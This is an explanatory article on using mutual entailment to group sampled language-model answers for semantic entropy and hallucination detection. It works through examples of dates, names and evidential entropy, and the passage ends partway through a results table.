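# Mutual entailment as a test of whether two answers mean the same

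## How sampled answers are grouped by mutual entailment

Mutual entailment, also called bidirectional entailment, is a test that treats two pieces of text as meaning the same thing if each follows from the other. Researchers use it to measure how consistent a large language model is. They ask the model one question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and look at how the answers are spread across the groups. If ten answers all fall into one group, the model is consistent on that question, but if they fall into seven or eight, a user has good reason to distrust the first answer.

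*Sampled answers* are several answers from the same model to the same question, differing only because the model's text is generated by random sampling. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten answers per question. In one of their examples, a model given the same prompt sometimes gives the target of the drug sotorasib as KRASG12 "C", which is right, and sometimes as KRASG12 "D", which is wrong. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations. The method does not detect an error that the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception from its training data, because all ten answers then agree.

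### One meaning, many strings

Comparing answers as strings of characters is easy, but it treats different wordings of the same answer as different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced the grouping method, uses the example "What is the capital of France?" The answers "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same, but if a model gives each about half the time, a string comparison finds two equally likely answers. Counting shared words is also unreliable, because answers with different meanings can have nearly the same wording. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Berlin is the capital of France" differ by one word, and the two sotorasib answers differ by one letter.

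Kuhn and colleagues instead want an *equivalence relation*, a relation that is reflexive (every answer means the same as itself), symmetric (if A means the same as B, then B means the same as A), and transitive (if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C). Such a relation divides any set into classes, with each member in exactly one class. In practice, each class is a *cluster*, a group of sampled answers that the method treats as having one meaning.

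*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an analysis of uncertainty methods for language models, describes a family of methods that use a relation to partition responses into equivalence classes, then estimate uncertainty from the distribution over those classes. Differences within a class don't affect the estimate, so it depends heavily on the test for whether two answers belong together.

### Entailment in both directions

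In logic, text A *entails* text B if B must be true whenever A is true. Ordinary language seldom meets this standard exactly, so work on language processing uses a looser one. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, say that A entails B if a person who reads and trusts A would infer that B is most likely true. In one of their examples, a sentence about when to administer the drugs that slow down Alzheimer's disease entails that drugs can slow the disease down. A health director's statement that something is "not a confirmed case of rabies" does not entail that anyone confirmed a case of rabies, even though the two sentences share many words.

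*Mutual entailment* holds when A entails B and B entails A. Entailment in one direction is not enough to show that two sentences mean the same. In an example from *Robust Machine Translation Evaluation with Entailment Features* (Padó, Galley and colleagues, 2009), "Three aid workers were kidnapped by pirates" entails "Three aid workers were kidnapped", but the shorter sentence does not entail the longer one, because the kidnappers could be anyone. Padó, Galley and colleagues wanted to score machine translations by whether they mean the same as a human reference translation. Because sameness of meaning is symmetric and entailment is not, they checked both directions, which detects translations that omit material as well as those that add it.

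The idea goes back at least to Culicover's *Paraphrase Generation and Information Retrieval from Stored Text* (1968). Culicover worked at IBM on retrieving passages of English from a computer's files. He observed that "same in meaning" is undefined for a machine that has no competent speaker to consult, and he looked for definitions that a mechanical procedure could apply. One of them uses entailment to distinguish two kinds of paraphrase. "This thing is a hatbox" entails "This thing is a container" but not the reverse, so he called the pair an "entailed paraphrase". If each entails the other, as with "the irate postman" and "the angry postman", he called the pair a "full paraphrase". Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis know of no earlier computational treatment of the subject. Kuhn and colleagues believe they were the first to use the two-way test to find matching answers in question answering.

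Much of the test's appeal is that researchers can use it without settling what meaning is, a question on which philosophers disagree. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this disagreement in a footnote and add that many of the considerations can be set aside for a specific model put to a specific use. The test requires only two yes-or-no judgements, whether B follows from A and whether A follows from B. People can make these judgements about a given pair without holding any theory of meaning, and classifiers that make them existed before anyone wanted to group sampled answers. The test is also sensitive to small differences in wording that change the meaning. Padó and colleagues give the pair "Peter is certainly from Lincolnshire" and "Peter is possibly from Lincolnshire", which are not equivalent because of a single adverb.

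But the two questions are less self-contained than they look. What follows from a text depends on what else one takes as known, and the logical version of the definition in Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis has a separate term for this. If $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ are the two meanings written as logical formulas and $K$ is the knowledge that speakers share, then A and B are paraphrases if and only if

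$$(\phi_A \land K) \models \phi_B \quad \text{and} \quad (\phi_B \land K) \models \phi_A,$$

where $\models$ stands for logical entailment. Suppose $K$ contains the rule that whoever painted a thing is someone whose work it is. Then "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "The Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci". The reverse needs a further rule, since a work need not be a painting. Whether the two sentences mean the same thus depends on what goes into $K$, and the survey concedes that this can be unclear. Culicover had met the same difficulty in another form: "The President of France laid a wreath" and "Charles de Gaulle laid a wreath" were paraphrases only for someone who knew who was president, and he thought it hopeless to expect a general mechanical procedure to cope with such cases.

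With $K$ fixed, strict mutual entailment is an equivalence relation because every text entails itself, checking both directions makes the test symmetric, and entailment is transitive. The reader's version, which uses "most likely", is not guaranteed to be transitive, and in practice the clusters can depend on the order in which the answers are compared.

### The procedure

The procedure of Kuhn and colleagues needs an *entailment judge*, meaning whatever decides entailment in a given system. It runs as follows.

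1. Sample a number of answers, M, from the model for one question.
2. Open a first cluster with the first answer. That answer becomes the cluster's *representative*, the one member with which the procedure compares later answers.
3. Take the next answer and pair it with the representative of an existing cluster. Ask the judge whether the representative entails the new answer, then whether the new answer entails the representative. The question stands in front of both texts, since "Paris" on its own states nothing.
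4. If the judge finds entailment both ways, add the answer to that cluster. If no existing cluster takes it, the answer opens a new one. Repeat until every answer has a place.
5. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster.
6. Compute the entropy of the resulting distribution over clusters.

Suppose the first three answers are "Paris", "London" and "It's Paris". "Paris" starts the first cluster. "London" fails the mutual entailment test against "Paris", so it starts a second. "It's Paris" joins the first cluster because it and "Paris" entail each other. The procedure compares a new answer with only one member of a cluster, even if the cluster contains other phrasings. This relies on transitivity, which implies that if a new answer matches one member, it should match the others.

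The shortcut reduces the number of questions put to the judge. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and each pair takes two questions, one in each direction, for a total of 90. The procedure needs all 90 only when every answer has a different meaning. When all ten mean the same, it needs nine pairs, or 18 questions. Either way, generating the answers takes most of the computing time, at least with a small judge.

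Later systems keep the outline of this procedure but vary the steps. *SENECA* (2026), a study of how to estimate entropy from few samples, uses the greedy procedure unchanged, under the name "strict entailment". *VISTA* (2026), which audits models that take images as well as text, tests every pair of answers in both directions, links the pairs that pass, and groups all answers connected by a chain of links into one cluster. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) again uses a representative for each cluster, but chooses the cluster's most probable answer. It also replaces the entailment test by asking a language model whether two responses give the same answer to the question, then comparing the probability of "yes" with that of "no". This is simpler but loses information, because when entailment holds in only one direction, the two-way test shows which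 answer says more.

### Two kinds of judge

The original work tests entailment with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a language-processing model much smaller than the one that generates the answers. It had been trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs with those three labels. The model takes the question with one answer, a separator, and the question with the other answer, and returns one label. A second run with the order swapped tests entailment in the other direction. The two answers count as equivalent only if both runs return "entailment".

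"Neutral" and "contradiction" therefore have the same effect, which is to put the two answers in separate clusters. "London" contradicts "Paris", so it gets its own cluster. An answer that is compatible with another but adds something to it is typically labelled "neutral" in one direction, so it also gets its own cluster.

A general language model with a suitable prompt can do the same job. Farquhar and colleagues gave the model a question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first answer semantically entails the second. The model had to reply with entailment, contradiction or neutral. For sentence-length answers they chose GPT-3.5 with this prompt, because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters and led to good detection of confabulations.

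Both kinds of judge remain in use. *SENECA* uses a newer DeBERTa model and puts the question before each answer, after removing the instruction to reply in a single brief sentence, which would distract the classifier. *Credal Large Language Models* keeps DeBERTa-large for the semantic-entropy baselines against which it compares its own method. *VISTA* prompts Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small general model, for a yes or a no in each direction. The prompt tells the model to ignore differences in wording or level of detail and to consider only whether the core claim of one response covers that of the other. A judge that follows this instruction applies a looser relation than entailment, though the algorithm is still called bidirectional entailment. Two systems that both use the term can therefore put the same answers into different clusters.

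### From clusters to semantic entropy

Entropy measures how widely probability spreads over a set of possibilities. It is zero when one possibility has all the probability, and it is highest when all of them are equally likely. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy of the distribution over clusters. Write $x$ for the question, $s$ for an answer and $c$ for a cluster. The model's probability for an answer, $p(s \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The probability of a meaning is the sum over the answers that express it,

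$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x),$$

and the semantic entropy, with natural logarithms, is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x).$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect with two imaginary sets of answers about the capital of France, both with likelihoods of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Answers | Entropy over strings | Cluster probabilities | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
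| Paris (0.5), Rome (0.4), London (0.1) | 0.94 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.94 |
| Paris (0.5), It's Paris (0.4), London (0.1) | 0.94 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 |

In the first set, no two answers share a meaning, so clustering changes nothing. The three terms, −0.5 ln 0.5, −0.4 ln 0.4 and −0.1 ln 0.1, are about 0.35, 0.37 and 0.23, and the entropy is their sum, about 0.94. In the second set, the two Paris answers form one cluster with probability 0.9. Its term, −0.9 ln 0.9, is about 0.09, and adding the 0.23 from London gives an entropy of about 0.33. Entropy computed over strings is the same for both sets, though a user would treat them very differently.

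*Discrete semantic entropy* does without token probabilities and uses the share of the samples in each cluster. If $n_c$ of the M answers fall into cluster $c$, then

$$SE_{\text{discrete}}(x) = -\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{M}\,\ln \frac{n_c}{M}.$$

Five answers of "Paris", four of "It's Paris" and one of "London" again give a score of 0.33. With ten samples, the score ranges from 0, when all the answers share a cluster, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when each has its own. Farquhar and colleagues introduced this form because GPT-4 did not provide its token probabilities when they ran their experiments, and found it performed about as well as the full form. LM-Polygraph, a software library for uncertainty estimation, offers both forms in *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*. One setting sums the likelihoods within a cluster, and another counts frequencies.

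A model can give far more answers than anyone samples, so the full form of the calculation covers only the meanings that appear in the sample. Long answers also have tiny probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Researchers often correct for this by averaging an answer's log-probability over its tokens, but the results are no longer true probabilities and can add up to more than one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore divide each cluster's figure by the sum across all clusters before they compute the entropy.

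The 2023 paper uses a different estimator, the unweighted average of −ln $p(c \mid x)$ over the clusters found. It would give about 1.20 for the second row of the table, where the definition gives 0.33, because it counts the rare London cluster as much as the common Paris one. Scores from the two formulas are not on the same scale, so anyone comparing values across papers has to check which formula was used.

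### What the scores are for, and how the grouping can fail

Semantic entropy is one of several numbers that can be computed from a set of clusters. An *agreement score* is any score based on how many sampled answers match, such as the share in the largest cluster, which is 0.9 in the second Paris example. Even the number of clusters can help indicate whether an answer is right. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per question from the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, an openly available model family. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they found an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model's answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. On CoQA, where the model answers from a supporting passage, the averages were 1.27 and 1.77.

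Researchers measure how well such a score picks out wrong answers by its *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the score ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. (The sentence explaining the measure in the 2023 paper reverses right and wrong.) On TriviaQA, the number of clusters had an AUROC of 0.79 and semantic entropy had 0.83. The gap was wider on CoQA, at 0.66 and 0.77.

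The grouping itself added only a modest benefit on TriviaQA, where entropy over strings, corrected for length, already reached 0.80. Farquhar and colleagues found a larger benefit with sentence-length answers: across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and entropy over strings 0.691. The two studies used different models and data sets, but one would expect grouping to help more with longer answers, because a full sentence can be rephrased in more ways than a one-word answer without changing its meaning.

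All these figures depend on the clusters, and the judge that forms them can make mistakes. A *false split* places two answers with the same meaning in different clusters. If the judge had failed to match "It's Paris" with "Paris", the second row of the table would have scored 0.94, the same as the first. A *false merge* places two answers with different meanings in one cluster. If "London" had been grouped with the other two, the entropy would have been zero and the agreement perfect.

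*Anchor and Check* (2026) reports an instance of the second error. For short answers, the paper normally counts two texts as matching only if they are identical after normalisation, which separates every paraphrase. It also reran two question sets, one of them TriviaQA, using a small NLI model to decide matches. In an audit of 200 pairs that this model had merged, 8% were clearly wrong. Switching to the NLI model also lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method on those two sets, by 1.1 to 2.6 points. The paper did not test how much of this drop the wrong merges caused, and it limits the finding to the one NLI model it tried. It notes that the harm may vary between scores. A comparison with one fixed answer is affected only by a wrong merge that involves that answer, but when entropy is computed over ten samples, a single wrong merge can change the size of several clusters.

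## An exact date and a bare year: answers of different granularity

Two correct answers can end up in different clusters even when the judge makes no mistake. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which their own method fails. They asked the language model LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when BSkyB, a British satellite broadcaster, launched its digital service. Of the three sampled answers they show, one gives only the year, 1998, and two give the date, 1 October 1998. The clustering separated the year from the dates, and the method flagged the question as a likely confabulation.

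The discrete semantic entropy of these three answers is

$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.37 + 0.27 = 0.64.$$

The entropy would be 0 if all three answers were in one cluster. A model that answers "Paris" twice and "London" once also scores 0.64, so the score does not distinguish a contradiction from a difference in *granularity*, meaning how precise an answer is. Entropy over strings gave the right verdict on the BSkyB question, but it does not handle dates any better. Calculated from simple counts, it is also 0.64 for these three strings, because the two dated sentences are identical. Farquhar and colleagues used a version based on token probabilities, and each score presumably has its own cut-off.

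The judge was right by the definition of entailment. Anyone who learns that the launch took place on 1 October 1998 can conclude that it took place in 1998, but the year alone isn't enough to infer the date, because 364 other days fit. The judge should therefore return "entailment" in one direction and "neutral" in the other, so mutual entailment fails. Background knowledge would let the judge infer the date from the year only if it included the launch date, and then the judge would need the correct answer before it could group the answers.

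Farquhar and colleagues still count the result as an error, because the method is supposed to detect answers that are arbitrary and wrong. Random sampling changed how much detail the model gave about the launch, but the answers never disagreed about when it happened. They grant that treating a date and a year as different answers would be correct in some contexts, but say the difference is probably irrelevant in this one. It is impossible to be certain from the question alone.

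### Two people with the same question

Suppose someone compiling a year-by-year timeline of British television types the BSkyB question. For this person, all three answers agree, and a warning would only prompt a needless check. Now suppose a lawyer types the same question to find out whether a contract signed in September 1998 came before the launch. The lawyer can't settle this from "1998", so one of the three answers is useless. Because both people typed the same question, we can't determine the right granularity from its wording alone.

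Some questions do specify the granularity of the answer. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, suggest rewording "When was Mark Bils born?" as "In what year was Mark Bils born?", though they warn that changing questions can create new answers and complicate the evaluation. Someone building a test set can reword questions this way, but a deployed system would have to infer which rewording its user had in mind. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, treat "1960" and "July 4, 1960" as equally valid answers to a question about when the United States flag got its 50th star, and add that the preferable level depends on what the asker presupposes. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, build this dependence into their definitions by counting answers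 in a space that leaves out distinctions irrelevant to the task, so someone still has to specify the task.

The split might also be defended on the grounds that a model that sometimes gives only the year may be uncertain about the day, in which case the extra entropy is a useful warning. People also answer less precisely when they are unsure. Yona and colleagues point out that we expect a parent to give a child's full date of birth, but someone asked about a celebrity may give only the year or the decade.

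There is little evidence that ordinary language models give coarser answers when they are uncertain, so a bare year from one is only weak evidence that it is uncertain about the day. When Yona and colleagues accepted coarser answers as correct, the measured accuracy of two PaLM 2 models rose by only about 5 points under standard ways of generating text. They take this to mean that the models tend to give detailed answers even when the details are wrong. Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *Granuscore*, likewise observed that when models answer incorrectly, they often keep to the level of detail that the question implies, whatever their confidence.

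Training can make a model more likely to give a coarser answer when its confidence is low. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) fine-tuned four models to give the most specific answer that their own samples or recognition tests supported. All four became more likely to give a coarser answer when the original model's confidence was low, on three sets of questions beyond the dates and places used in the main training. The odds of a coarser answer were 11.26 times higher at low confidence for one model and data set, but only 1.31 times higher for another. If a model has learned this habit, a mixture of dates and years in its answers contains information about its confidence, and a clustering rule that merges them discards that information.

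### Settling the matter in the judge's instructions

The three-way prompt that Farquhar and colleagues gave their judge doesn't mention precision, so a judge that follows it treats the bare year and the exact date as different in meaning. This suits the lawyer and requires no guess about the asker's purpose, but it makes any model that varies its level of detail look uncertain.

A judge that follows *VISTA*'s instruction to disregard level of detail should instead merge the BSkyB answers, which suits the timeline. The instruction makes sense for *VISTA*, which looks for models that take an unusual stance on what an image shows. If one model's answers about a photograph of a McDonald's all focus on labour exploitation, it hardly matters that some list more abuses than others. *VISTA*'s robustness checks replace the judge and tighten the clustering rule but keep this instruction, so they don't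 show how much the results depend on it.

When Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 when Mark Bils was born, the sampled answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three have the right year but the wrong day. The *VISTA* prompt has the judge compare "core claims", but the core claim of "March 22, 1958" could be either that Bils was born on that day or that he was born in that year. On the second reading, the judge puts three contradictory answers in one cluster, and the model appears perfectly consistent.

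Farquhar and colleagues used a third rule for another task, checking claims in biographies. It treats two answers as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. They adopted it because their NLI model missed some entailments, but it also handles both examples as the timeline's author would want. The table gives the discrete semantic entropy under each rule, assuming a judge that follows the rule exactly, and adds a rule that compares only years.

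| Rule for joining two answers | BSkyB: the year once, the date twice | Bils: three rival dates in 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment in both directions | 0.64 | 1.10 |
| Same core claim, ignoring detail | 0 | 0 or 1.10, depending on the reading |
| Entailment in at least one direction, no contradiction | 0 | 1.10 |
| Same year | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the bottom right corner is correct for someone who wants to know the year Bils was born. It would mislead a user who saw "May 19, 1958" beside a perfect agreement score, because the score would seem to cover the day as well as the year. The third rule avoids this, but the lawyer would still see the BSkyB answers marked as agreeing. The rule also has a problem when a bare year appears among conflicting dates, because the year is consistent with all of them.

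Actual judges don't follow any of these rules exactly. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) report that standard NLI models handle varied date formats poorly and often treat nearby dates, such as 19 and 20 December 1988, as equivalent. They also often fail to match "20" with "twenty". Mutual entailment can therefore treat two different days as the same answer, yet treat a date and its year as different answers. Lamb and colleagues convert numbers to digits and dates to a standard year-month-day form so ordinary code can compare them. This solves the formatting problem, but someone still has to choose whether to compare days or years.

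### Reference answers have a granularity too

To test an uncertainty score, researchers need to know which answers were right, and they usually decide this by comparing each answer with a reference answer from the data set. The reference may be more or less precise than the answer. In the BSkyB example, Farquhar and colleagues' table lists "1 October 1998" as the model's answer and a full sentence giving only the year as the reference. (The two entries may have been swapped, since the instructions asked the model for full sentences.) Either way, the grader has to decide whether a date matches a year.

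The grader was GPT-4, prompted to judge whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one in the context of the question. If it applies this test strictly and rejects a correct answer, the high entropy from the clustering counts as a successfully detected error. If it is lenient and accepts the answer, the same entropy counts as a false alarm. Strict grading therefore hides the false split, and it can raise the AUROC when the clusters and the labels share this mistake.

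Kamalloo and colleagues collected the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions and found 493 that people judged correct although they did not match the reference word for word. Of these, 15.0% failed to match because of a difference in granularity. A language model used as the grader marked most of the granularity cases correct, which is some reassurance about GPT-4. But they prompted the model to judge only whether the candidate was correct, and a year can be a correct answer without meaning the same as a date.

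Yona and colleagues measured the problem on a larger scale by giving each of 12,452 questions an ordered list of correct answers, from most to least specific. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" the list runs from Westcliff-on-Sea through Essex to England. They generated the coarser entries with a language model and descriptions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They checked 358 answers by hand and found no factual errors, though some entries were trivial or in the wrong order. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any entry. A separate informativeness score gives a match with entry $i$ the weight $e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$, where $\lambda$ sets how quickly coarser answers lose value.

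With ordinary decoding, 49.5% of the answers from PaLM 2-L, the larger of the two models tested, matched the original reference, and another 5.6% matched only a coarser entry. A conventional evaluation would thus have marked about a tenth of the correct answers as wrong. Scoring similarity of meaning with BLEURT, an automatic metric, did not help, because the coarser correct answers averaged 0.28, close to the 0.26 for wrong answers and far below the 0.83 for answers that matched the reference.

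Researchers have not settled on one convention for grading dates. If the reference gives only a year, Lamb and colleagues accept any date within that year, which would let through an invented day. Ellinger and Groh mark such an answer wrong because the reference can't confirm the extra detail, so a model can be penalised for a correct date that is more specific than the database entry. If the reference is a full date, Ellinger and Groh accept the bare year, whereas the check that Lamb and colleagues describe requires the month and day to match as well. A method may therefore score differently under the two conventions, even with identical answers and clusters.

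A model can be much more accurate about years than about full dates. Ellinger and Groh tested Ministral 3 3B, a small model, on the birth and death dates of prominent people, and 38.36% of its answers were correct as given. Cutting every finer answer back to the year raised this to 74.53%. More than a third of the answers had the right year but the wrong month or day, so this model's reliability on dates depends largely on how precise a date the user needs.

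They also tried to put a number on what a coarser answer is worth. They treat an answer that narrows a date only to within 1,000 years as worth nothing and an exact day as worth 1. The value of a correct answer that leaves a span of $\Omega$ years is then

$$G = \frac{\ln(1000/\Omega)}{\ln(1000 \times 365)},$$

which gives a year about 0.54 and a decade about 0.36. A wrong answer scores −1 at any level, and no answer scores 0. The formula is more informative than a yes or no, but it assigns "1998" the same 0.54 for every user, although the year is worth everything to the timeline's author and nothing to the lawyer. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that their measure overlooks such differences in context.

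Where the answers allow it, it is better to report agreement at each level and let the user choose. Ellinger and Groh do something similar when they prepare their training data. They sample 20 answers and look for the finest value that at least 16 of them support. In the BSkyB example, two of the three answers support 1 October and all three support 1998. For Bils, only one of the three supports any given day, but all three support 1958. Reporting both counts distinguishes a model that sometimes leaves out the day from one that makes it up, and it lets the timeline's author and the lawyer each apply their own standard.

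The method needs a known set of levels, ordered from specific to general. A simple program can work out the month, year and decade from a date, but for places Ellinger and Groh had to look up each city's region and country in Wikidata. Most other answers have no such levels. Two annotators compared 200 pairs of answers from a wider range of questions, marking one answer as more specific, both as equally specific, or the pair as not comparable. They agreed on only 68% of the pairs.

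## Queen Elizabeth or Elizabeth II: a vague answer that fits several specific ones

A fixed rule can shorten a date to its year, but names have no standard levels of precision, and a shortened name can fit several people. In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model asked which monarch's coronation William Walton composed the march "Crown Imperial" for. The model's five sampled answers are "george vi", "george VI", "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii". The correct answer is George VI, who was crowned in 1937.

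"Queen Elizabeth II" entails "Queen Elizabeth", but "Queen Elizabeth" does not entail "Queen Elizabeth II", because it could also mean Elizabeth I. Mutual entailment therefore puts the two answers in separate clusters, as it does with a date and its year. The two spellings of George VI share a third cluster, and Edward VIII is alone in a fourth.

How vague "Queen Elizabeth" is depends on what information the judge has. The fact that Walton lived in the twentieth century rules out Elizabeth I. It doesn't establish that the answer means Elizabeth II, because George VI's wife, who was crowned with him in 1937, was also called Queen Elizabeth.

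### The cost of splitting and the cost of joining

The example gives "george vi" a probability of 0.4 and each of the other four answers 0.1, for a total of 0.8. Dividing each cluster's probability by this total gives 0.625 for George VI and 0.125 for each of the other three. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues measure entropy in bits, using logarithms to base 2, so their figures are about 1.44 times what natural logarithms would give. With the two Elizabeths apart, the semantic entropy is

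$$0.625\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.625} + 3 \times 0.125\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.125} \approx 0.424 + 1.125 = 1.55 \text{ bits},$$

and with the two Elizabeths joined it is

$$0.625\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.625} + 0.25\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.25} + 0.125\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.125} \approx 0.424 + 0.5 + 0.375 = 1.30 \text{ bits}.$$

The paper's table gives the semantic entropy as 2. That would be right for four equally likely clusters, but these are not equally likely, so the entry may be a slip or 1.55 rounded to a whole number. The new method scores the same answers at 1.83 bits, which looks like a decrease in uncertainty from 2 but is actually an increase from 1.55.

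Putting "Queen Elizabeth" and "Elizabeth II" in separate groups adds 0.25 bits, the same as if the model had said "Queen Victoria" instead of "Queen Elizabeth", so partial agreement is counted as full disagreement.

The obvious fix, joining two answers if either one entails the other, can put answers about different people in the same cluster. Suppose a model answers "Elizabeth I" four times out of ten, "Elizabeth II" four times and "Queen Elizabeth" twice. Mutual entailment gives three clusters and an entropy of 1.52 bits. Under the relaxed rule, "Queen Elizabeth" matches both of the specific answers, so a system that groups answers by chains of links, as *VISTA* does, puts all ten in one cluster. The entropy falls to zero, even though the model named the two queens equally often.

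Farquhar and colleagues' rule for biographies also requires that neither answer contradict the other, but this doesn't solve the problem. "Queen Elizabeth" contradicts neither "Elizabeth I" nor "Elizabeth II". Those two answers contradict each other, but a procedure that compares each new answer only with "Queen Elizabeth" never compares them. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) relaxes the test differently, by checking whether two answers are similar in both directions. Similarity is not transitive either, so its procedure compares every pair of answers instead of relying on representatives.

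### Treating a vague answer as a set of possibilities

Another option is to keep the answers separate but record which one entails the other. Da, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation*. They objected to earlier methods that averaged the entailment probabilities in the two directions, because the average hides which answer is more specific. They built a graph with arrows in both directions between every pair of answers, weighted each arrow mainly by the probability of entailment in that direction, and computed an uncertainty score from the whole graph.

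Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues instead use evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, an extension of probability theory that can assign probability to a set of possibilities without dividing it among the members. This probability is the set's *mass*, and it represents evidence that the truth lies somewhere in the set, without indicating where. A vague answer fits this description well. Computing their score, *evidential semantic entropy* (EVSE), takes five steps.

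1. Sample the answers and compute each one's probability, without adjusting for length.
2. Cluster the answers by mutual entailment, but keep a record of any entailment that holds in only one direction. In the example, the record shows that the "queen elizabeth ii" cluster entails the "queen elizabeth" cluster. (A preliminary step merges answers that entail each other in a loop.)
3. List possibilities that exclude one another, so that each cluster corresponds to one or more of them. Here there are five: George VI, Elizabeth II, another Queen Elizabeth, Edward VIII, and anyone else. "Queen elizabeth" corresponds to the set containing Elizabeth II and the other Elizabeth.
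4. Give each cluster's probability to its set. Give the probability of all the answers that the model could have produced but did not, here 0.2, to the set of all five possibilities.
5. Divide the mass of each set evenly among its members, add up what each possibility receives, and take the entropy.

In symbols, if $m(A)$ is the mass of a set $A$ and $|A|$ is the number of its members, a possibility $\theta$ receives

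$$\text{BetP}(\theta) = \sum_{A \ni \theta} \frac{m(A)}{|A|}.$$

This is known as the *pignistic probability*. For the five answers it works out as follows.

| Possibility | From answers naming only this person | From "queen elizabeth" | From unobserved answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George VI | 0.50 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Elizabeth II | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Another Queen Elizabeth | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
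| Edward VIII | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Anyone else | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The five terms of the entropy are about 0.480, 0.455, 0.313, 0.397 and 0.186, which add up to 1.83 bits.

In the paper's second version of the example, each of the five observed answers is half as likely, which leaves a probability of 0.6 for unobserved answers. Semantic entropy is still 1.55 bits, because dividing by the observed answers' combined probability cancels the halving. EVSE rises to 2.20 bits, which is reasonable when the observed answers account for only 40% of the total probability.

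In step 1, the probability left for unobserved answers is meaningful only if the probabilities of the observed ones are computed correctly. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, illustrate this with the answers "vatican" and "vatican city". Suppose the model starts with "vatican" with probability 0.8, then stops with probability 0.6 or continues with "city" with probability 0.4. Ignoring the stopping step gives 0.8 for "vatican" and 0.32 for "vatican city", a total of 1.12. The total exceeds 1 because 0.8 is the probability that an answer begins with "vatican", which already includes "vatican city". Counting the token that ends the text gives 0.48 for "vatican" and 0.32 for "vatican city", which leaves 0.2 for all other answers.

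EVSE avoids the false merge because Elizabeth I and Elizabeth II would remain separate possibilities however often the model output "Queen Elizabeth". But the even division of probability in step 5 is a convention. It assigns half the probability of "queen elizabeth" to some other Elizabeth whom no sampled answer specified, although a judge who knew Walton's dates would assign much more of it to Elizabeth II. EVSE also can detect a vague answer only when the sample contains a more specific one. If all five answers were "queen elizabeth", EVSE would treat them as a single possibility and give the same score as for five answers of "queen elizabeth ii" with the same total probability.

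### Results from forty experiments

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested EVSE on ten openly available models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all released in 2023, with 7 to 40 billion parameters. They used four data sets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions (questions people entered into Google) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). That makes 40 combinations of model and data set, each with 500 questions. They prompted each model to answer as briefly as possible and drew five answers per question. They used DeBERTa-large to judge entailment and GPT-4o mini to judge whether a separate answer, drawn at low temperature (with little randomness), was correct.

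EVSE's AUROC was higher than semantic entropy's in 37 of the 40 experiments, lower in two, and equal in one. The average gain was 0.018. The table shows six of the experiments, including the largest gain and both losses. Its last column gives the results of using only the probability of unobserved answers as the score, with no clustering.

| Model and data set | Semantic entropy | EVSE | Unobserved probability alone |
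|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQuAD | 0.689 ± 0.033 | 0.740 ± 0.030 | 0.722 ± 0.032 |
| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 0.822 ± 0.027 | 0.854 ± 0.023 | 0.836 ± 0.023 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.755 ± 0.025 | 0.775 ± 0.025 | 0.782 ± 0.024 |
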